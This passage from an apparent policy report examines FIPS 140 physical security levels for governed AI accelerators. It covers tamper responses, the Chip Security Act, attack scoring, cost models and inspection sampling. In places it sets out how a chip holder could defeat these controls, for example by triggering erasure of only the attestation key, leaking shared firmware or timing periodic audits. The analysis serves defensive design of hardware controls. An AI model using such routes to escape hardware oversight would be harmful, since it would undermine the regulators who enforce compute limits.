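The studies make a narrow boundary look riskier, although they did not test a FIPS physical level. If a vendor certifies only the die and lets it store SSPs in outside memory, the encryption has to withstand an attacker who can watch every write for months. HBM is harder to reach than a memory module because it has no slot and its wires stay inside the package, but deterministic encryption would have the same weakness if an attacker reached those wires.

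### Level 4 envelopes and the missing attacks

The public record contains little about Level 4 envelopes. In 2001 the University of Cambridge wrote that nobody knew of a physical attack that would extract keys from the IBM 4758. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne wrote that nobody had publicly broken the Level 4 devices then on sale. Neither statement rules out an attack that somebody kept private or published somewhere obscure.

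How strongly a lack of published breaks suggests that an envelope is secure depends on how many capable teams have tried to break it, which nobody outside those teams knows. Suppose that each team has a 50 percent chance of breaking a weak envelope and a 5 percent chance of breaking a strong one, and that one successful team in five publishes. The chance that no break is published after n independent attempts is (1 − 0.5 × 0.2)ⁿ for the weak envelope and (1 − 0.05 × 0.2)ⁿ for the strong one.

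| Teams that tried | Chance of silence if weak | Chance of silence if strong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

After five attempts, the absence of any reported break is only 1.6 times as likely for a strong envelope as for a weak one. Starting from even odds, that raises the probability that the envelope is strong to about 62 percent. No reported breaks after 50 attempts would be very good evidence that it is strong.

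The true number of attempts by researchers who publish is probably closer to five. Ledger noted that security teams seldom evaluate hardware security modules because the devices are expensive and kept in secure locations, and that almost no independent information about them exists. Level 4 devices are even rarer. Intelligence agencies may have tried more often, but they have little reason to announce a success.

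AI accelerators would change those incentives, because their holders would own thousands of units and could gain a great deal by defeating their physical security. A Level 4 accelerator might therefore face more serious attempts in its first two years than IBM's cards have in twenty. If so, the cards' good record would be a poor guide to how well the accelerator would resist attack.

#### How many devices have physical Level 3 or 4

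The usual statistics don't count active certificates by physical level, which would show how much experience laboratories have with each one. sec-certs' *FIPS 140* charts certificates by overall level and by embodiment. The overall figures give only a minimum count of modules that reach a given physical level, because they miss products such as Apple's key-storage module and the YubiKey, which meet physical Level 3 but have a lower overall level.

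Finding the full number would require reading the list of exceptions on each active certificate. The total would still overstate the number of different designs, because vendors often have several certificates for closely related products.

The Level 4 certificates for IBM's cards and the ENFORCER R1 are historical and predate the requirement to protect against induced faults, so their age matters more than their number.

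### What a level promises

Defenders of FIPS 140 reply to cases like these that a level certifies that a module meets stated requirements, not that it is immune to attack. The certificates support this view. Manuals.plus' copy of a *FIPS 140-2 Consolidated Validation Certificate* says that the two agencies did not test any product's reliability and give no warranty. CERT-EU similarly concluded from the PSI-E2 case that validation is not enough to guarantee that a module is secure.

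Neither the IBM 4758 failure nor TEE.fail was the fault of a physical security level. The IBM 4758's enclosure did what its level required, and nobody had certified the memory slots in the TEE.fail server against a technician attaching a circuit board.

The PSI-E2's certificate rated its authentication and firmware at Level 3, but an attacker with no password took over the card. The vendor may have met every written requirement, but a customer who paid for Level 3 had good reason to expect more from those two functions.

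Vendors also encourage buyers to misunderstand what certification covers. SanDisk and Verbatim sold their drives as "FIPS Edition", although the program that checked the password was outside the certified module. Few buyers would have known to ask whether the certification covered that program, and the product name gave them no reason to ask.

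## Writing a physical security level into a requirement for governed accelerators

A rule that required "FIPS 140-3 Level 3" and nothing more would let a vendor certify one small block of an accelerator and leave the rest open to tampering by the holder. Most proposals for governed accelerators treat FIPS 140 as a model to adapt but give little detail on how to adapt it.

### How governance proposals use FIPS 140

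*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), a short memo on FlexHEG, lists a "FIPS 140-style active mesh" as one way to detect a break-in and links the phrase to a description of Level 4. But the memo's own standard is stricter than Level 4, which requires only that the module erase its secrets. Under the memo's standard, there must be no workable way to bypass the checks and still have a device that runs, even with highly sophisticated tampering.

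In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggested a modified FIPS 140-3 process for verifying completed systems. A year later, Petrie and Aarne suggested a similar process for the guarantee processor, the component that checks the accelerator's work. The first process would test the whole device, whose restrictions the holder wants to remove, while the second would test only the guarantee processor. The 2024 report also describes products from IBM and Private Machines as FIPS 140-3 Level 4 devices, although their certificates were for FIPS 140-2. A regulator who relied on that description would think Level 4 of the current standard had a longer record than it does.

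*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes standards similar to Levels 3 and 4, with extensions for side channels and high-performance hardware, and suggests routine audits against them. It also warns that existing security components were designed for other threats and would attract far more determined attackers once they enforced rules on AI.

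The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts from the attacker instead. The published summary of CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) names no FIPS level but distinguishes three contexts, which O'Gara and colleagues quote in full:

- In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery.
- In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid getting caught.
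- In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very large amounts and do not care who finds out.

CNAS considers that tamper evidence may be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. The possibility of inspection is a better starting point for a rule than a security level, because the same package could be adequate against a company that fears inspection but nearly useless against a state that has expelled inspectors.

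### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, could soon give regulators a reason to choose a physical security level. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill with minimal changes. That made it likely to become law, but Congress had not yet passed it.

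A June 2026 text from the US House of Representatives (2026) gives the Commerce Secretary a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition of such a mechanism from the version that a House committee passed in March. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and even periodic audits at the customer's site.

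Neither the definition nor the main requirement specifies a FIPS level or any other measure of tamper resistance. The bill as introduced (reproduced on congress.wiki) requires license holders to report credible information about tampering, but that requirement can't make tampering detectable. Commerce would have to decide how much tamper resistance "reliable" implies, and no official guidance appears to specify a level for accelerators yet.

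The bill also limits what a regulator could require after a break-in. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety page supporting the bill, quotes a clause saying that the Act may not be read to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch". The page claims that the Act forbids kill switches, but the quoted clause only keeps the Act from requiring them, so a vendor could still add one voluntarily. If the clause survives, Commerce could probably require an accelerator to erase its attestation key, because the accelerator would keep computing, but it probably could not require the accelerator to stop.

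### When erasing a key stops the accelerator

FIPS 140 protects sensitive security parameters (SSPs), while a rule that limits computing needs an accelerator that cannot run once its limits are removed. Erasing a secret achieves this only if the accelerator needs that secret to run and the accelerator's holder cannot replace or bypass it.

| What the module erases or changes | Effect | What the holder would have to do |
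|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Computing continues without signed reports | Nothing |
| Key to firmware that all units share | The accelerator will not start | Get one decrypted copy and make the chip accept it |
| Calibration values unique to the unit | Some circuits or links stop working | Repeat the factory's tuning |
| Key for checking operating licenses | The accelerator refuses to run | Bypass the check in the silicon |
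| One-time bits wired into the arithmetic circuits | The arithmetic fails | Repair the bits inside each die |

If a tamper response erases only the attestation key, it can help the holder, because the accelerator keeps computing without reporting. This is acceptable if the regulator can investigate when the reports stop. If nobody can investigate, the holder can escape the limits by triggering the tamper response.

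O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting the key that a GPU needs to boot, a method some hardware security modules already use. As with a guard chip, the weakness is that one decrypted copy of the shared firmware could work on every unit. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak such a copy. Encrypting each unit's firmware under a different key doesn't help, because every copy decrypts to the same program.

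Calibration values are harder to share. O'Gara and colleagues mention the constants that a chip's input and output circuits need, which could differ from unit to unit. If they do, a leak from one accelerator would not free the others. But the manufacturer's tuning procedure is a shared secret, and a holder who obtained it could recalibrate every unit.

The design in the last row of the table, which Petrie and colleagues describe, relies on no secret. Thousands or millions of one-time bits are spread throughout the GPU. When a sensor detects tampering, energy stored in nearby capacitors sets the bits, and components such as the multiplication circuits stop working. Petrie and colleagues leave open whether an automated focused ion beam could repair the bits quickly. A FIPS laboratory would have no reason to investigate this, because the bits are not SSPs and FIPS does not require disabling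 the arithmetic.

A governed accelerator needs a physical security level, but the level alone isn't enough for enforcement. If the holder can copy the attestation key, a regulator can't trust any of the accelerator's reports, however well the arithmetic circuits are protected. An enforcement rule has to require key protection and permanent disablement separately, with a test for each.

### What attack scores would add

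Unlike FIPS laboratories, Common Criteria evaluators estimate how hard each attack is. They give points for the time, expertise, design knowledge, device samples, and equipment it requires. For smart cards and similar chips, they score developing an attack separately from repeating it on another device, then add the two scores. AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade of vulnerability analysis, requires every attack the evaluators can find to score at least 31 points.

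Suppose a holder develops an attack on an accelerator's security processor without any inside information:

| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month: 5 | Less than a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Experts in several fields: 7 | One expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 100: 2 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Custom-built: 5 | Custom-built: 6 |
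| Total | 19 | 14 |

The attack scores 33, so the chip passes. Yet a holder with 20 workstations, each opening one chip a week, could free about 1,000 accelerators a year. If a skilled technician could repeat the attack within a day using specialized but purchasable equipment, the second column would fall to 9 points and the total to 28, and the chip would fail. The score therefore penalizes attacks that are easy to repeat, which a FIPS level does not. But it is of little use for judging resistance to a state, because the time scale stops at "more than a month", so a five-year program earns the same 5 points as a six-week project.

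The payment card industry (PCI) uses a similar points system in its requirements for hardware security modules. These requirements are closer to what a regulator wants in one respect, because a module that detects tampering must become inoperable as well as erase its secrets. PCI also distinguishes modules for controlled environments from those that can operate anywhere. A governed accelerator belongs in the second group, since its holder controls the environment.

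| Result | What it tells a regulator | What it leaves open about a state |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 physical Level 3 | The module resisted ordinary tools | Whether a failure-analysis laboratory could open it |
| FIPS 140-3 physical Level 4 | The module detected the intrusions tried and has protection against induced faults | Whether there is an undetected route, and what each further unit would cost |
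| AVA_VAN.5 | The attacks found are hard for a skilled, well-equipped team | What a much larger team would find in several years |
| PCI approval | The attacks found reach a set score, and tampering disables the module | The same, and whether the result applies to anything but payment hardware |

None of these results shows that a module would withstand an attack by a state. Even AVA_VAN.5 depends on what the evaluators find, and many evaluations missed the flaw behind EUCLEAK.

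A regulator mostly needs the cost of each freed accelerator, which no certificate gives. Let F be the cost of developing the attack, N the number of accelerators the holder frees, v the cost of each attempt and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt destroys an accelerator worth P, the average cost is

c = F/N + (v + (1 − s)P)/s

With F = $50 million, N = 10,000, v = $2,000 and P = $30,000, each freed accelerator costs about $10,600 if 90 percent of attempts succeed. If only half succeed, it costs $39,000, more than the accelerator itself. Development adds only $5,000 per unit in both cases, which would matter little to a large holder. A tamper response helps most by making failures frequent and expensive. But if it erases only the attestation key, a "failed" attempt still leaves a working accelerator, and the cost of failure disappears.

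### Could China accept the same text?

On paper, the United States and China use nearly the same standard, which would make an international agreement easier to write. FIPS 140-3 uses the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790. China's GM/T 0028, an industry standard that its cryptography regulator first issued in 2014, closely follows that edition and has the same four levels and 11 areas. GB/T 37092, from 2018, made much the same requirements a national standard. A negotiator could therefore refer to "physical security Level 3" and expect both sides to understand roughly the same thing.

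Certificates from different national programs are not interchangeable, even when the underlying standards share text. Chinese laboratories test modules that use China's own algorithms, such as SM2 and SM4, while the CMVP accepts only algorithms that NIST has approved. Each program also has its own guidance and accredits its own laboratories. Japan and South Korea also run programs based on ISO/IEC 19790, but a certificate from either does not by itself satisfy the US federal requirement. Common Criteria has a formal recognition arrangement, but China is not a member, and the arrangement generally covers only levels well below AVA_VAN.5.

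The larger problem is trust in the hardware. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, calls hardware auditability the biggest problem. Drilling into a module does not show whether its designer left a back door. Petrie and Aarne add that a state might join the design effort to introduce a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure that a particular laser can defeat. They suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

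Mutual recognition of certificates therefore seems unrealistic for accelerators that enforce a treaty. Joint testing is more plausible, and the physical requirements are the easiest part to share because they don't depend on the choice of algorithm. Laboratories from both sides could draw samples at random from the production line, attack them under one test plan and compare the results.

### A model specification

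The specification below has one version for a holder who accepts inspections and one for an owner who may openly break the rules. The first uses existing techniques, although no accelerator is known to meet all of it. The second describes a sealed card that nobody has built.

| Item | Holder under inspection | Openly hostile owner |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Security processor, usage counters and license check, all on the compute die | Whole card, including compute dies, HBM, firmware flash and voltage regulators |
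| Embodiment | Single-chip, with the package as outer perimeter | Multiple-chip embedded |
| Physical level | Level 3, plus numbered seals on the card | Level 4 |
| Assets beyond SSPs | Usage counts, clock and firmware version | The same, plus the arithmetic circuits and links to other accelerators |
| Tamper response | As Level 3 requires; an inspector visits if reports stop | Erase all SSPs and permanently disable the arithmetic |
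| Unpowered state | Potting and seals still work; the holder must explain gaps in reports | Sensors run on a battery; losing it disables the accelerator |
| Added attack testing | Voltage glitching, power and electromagnetic measurement, seal removal by specialists | The same, plus long attacks with failure-analysis equipment |
| Revalidation | After any change to the boundary's hardware or the seals | The same, and after any change to the card |

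In both versions, the rule should name FIPS 140-3 and state the physical level as well as the overall level. It should also forbid the vendor from excluding any listed asset from the requirements. Otherwise, a vendor could draw the boundary around the whole card and then exempt the compute dies.

#### Under inspection

The inspection version depends on the holder's fear of getting caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

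Suppose a holder has tampered with 1 percent of 10,000 accelerators, and an inspector examines 300 at random. If the inspector recognizes half of the tampered units he examines, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)³⁰⁰ ≈ 78 percent

If he recognizes only one in ten, the chance falls to 26 percent. Johnston's team defeated seals easily, so the regulator should measure his recognition rate with deliberately tampered units before relying on it.

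Sampling works badly against a holder who needs to tamper with only one accelerator. The same inspection has a 1.5 percent chance of finding a single tampered unit among the 10,000, and one stolen attestation key is enough to sign false reports. The specification therefore requires Level 3 around the keys, even though tamper evidence would be enough for the rest of the card. The regulator should also give every unit its own key, reject reports that show the same key in two places, and account for every accelerator. Petrie and Aarne note that a holder could claim that a few tampered units were lost.

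Inspections must also be unannounced. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits could let a holder move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound for any scheme of this kind, because inspectors who come on a predictable schedule will mostly see what the holder has prepared for them.

#### Against an openly hostile owner

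Tamper-evident seals won't deter an owner who has expelled the inspectors, so the accelerator has to disable itself when tampered with. This should be a separate pass-or-fail requirement. To test it, the laboratory should trigger the tamper response and then try to run calculations with replacement firmware and outside power, because a module that no longer boots normally might still compute.

The accelerator must be able to disable itself while unplugged. The 2024 memo suggests batteries, power during shipment, or a circuit that destroys the chip when power runs out. The last is the hardest for an attacker to defeat, since cutting the power triggers the response, but a dead battery would also ruin an honest customer's accelerator. The specification should require a long warning before the battery fails and a way to replace it without interrupting the sensors. Accelerators should also leave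 the factory unable to compute until someone has closed and activated the enclosure, because a thief could otherwise take unprotected units from the supply chain.

The regulator should hire the team that runs the added attack tests, so that the vendor can't choose a lenient one. The team should have the design documents and enough samples to practice on, and it should report each attack's success rate (s in the cost formula) and the cost of repeating it (v). CNAS also recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips, which would bring in attackers who don't work for a laboratory.

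Requiring the hostile-owner version now would ban every accelerator on the market. CNAS proposes export licenses that depend on both the destination and the chip's security features. A regulator could start by applying the inspection version to countries that admit inspectors and holding back exports elsewhere until a sealed card has passed. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to achieve adequate hardware security.

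#### Keeping the approval current

A FIPS certificate can stay active while the threat changes, so the rule needs its own conditions:

1. The regulator suspends new approvals when someone publishes a working attack on the same security block or enclosure, until the vendor shows that it fails on this accelerator.
2. A security block that moves to a new chip needs fresh physical tests at the required level, because NIST's porting route covers physical security only at Level 1.
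3. The vendor repeats the added attack tests for every new package, board, lid adhesive or potting material, even if the CMVP treats the change as minor.
4. Each year, the regulator takes a few accelerators from holders and checks that they match the samples the laboratory tested.
5. If a firmware fix closes a hole in the reporting or license check, holders have a fixed period to install it before their licenses lapse.
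6. An accelerator may go on sale with a provisional approval, based on the independent attack tests, while its FIPS report is in the queue.

The last condition allows provisional approval because certification is too slow for the pace of the industry. The H100 got its certificate after a 29-month wait, and a rule without provisional approval would push buyers toward older accelerators or sellers who ignore the rule.
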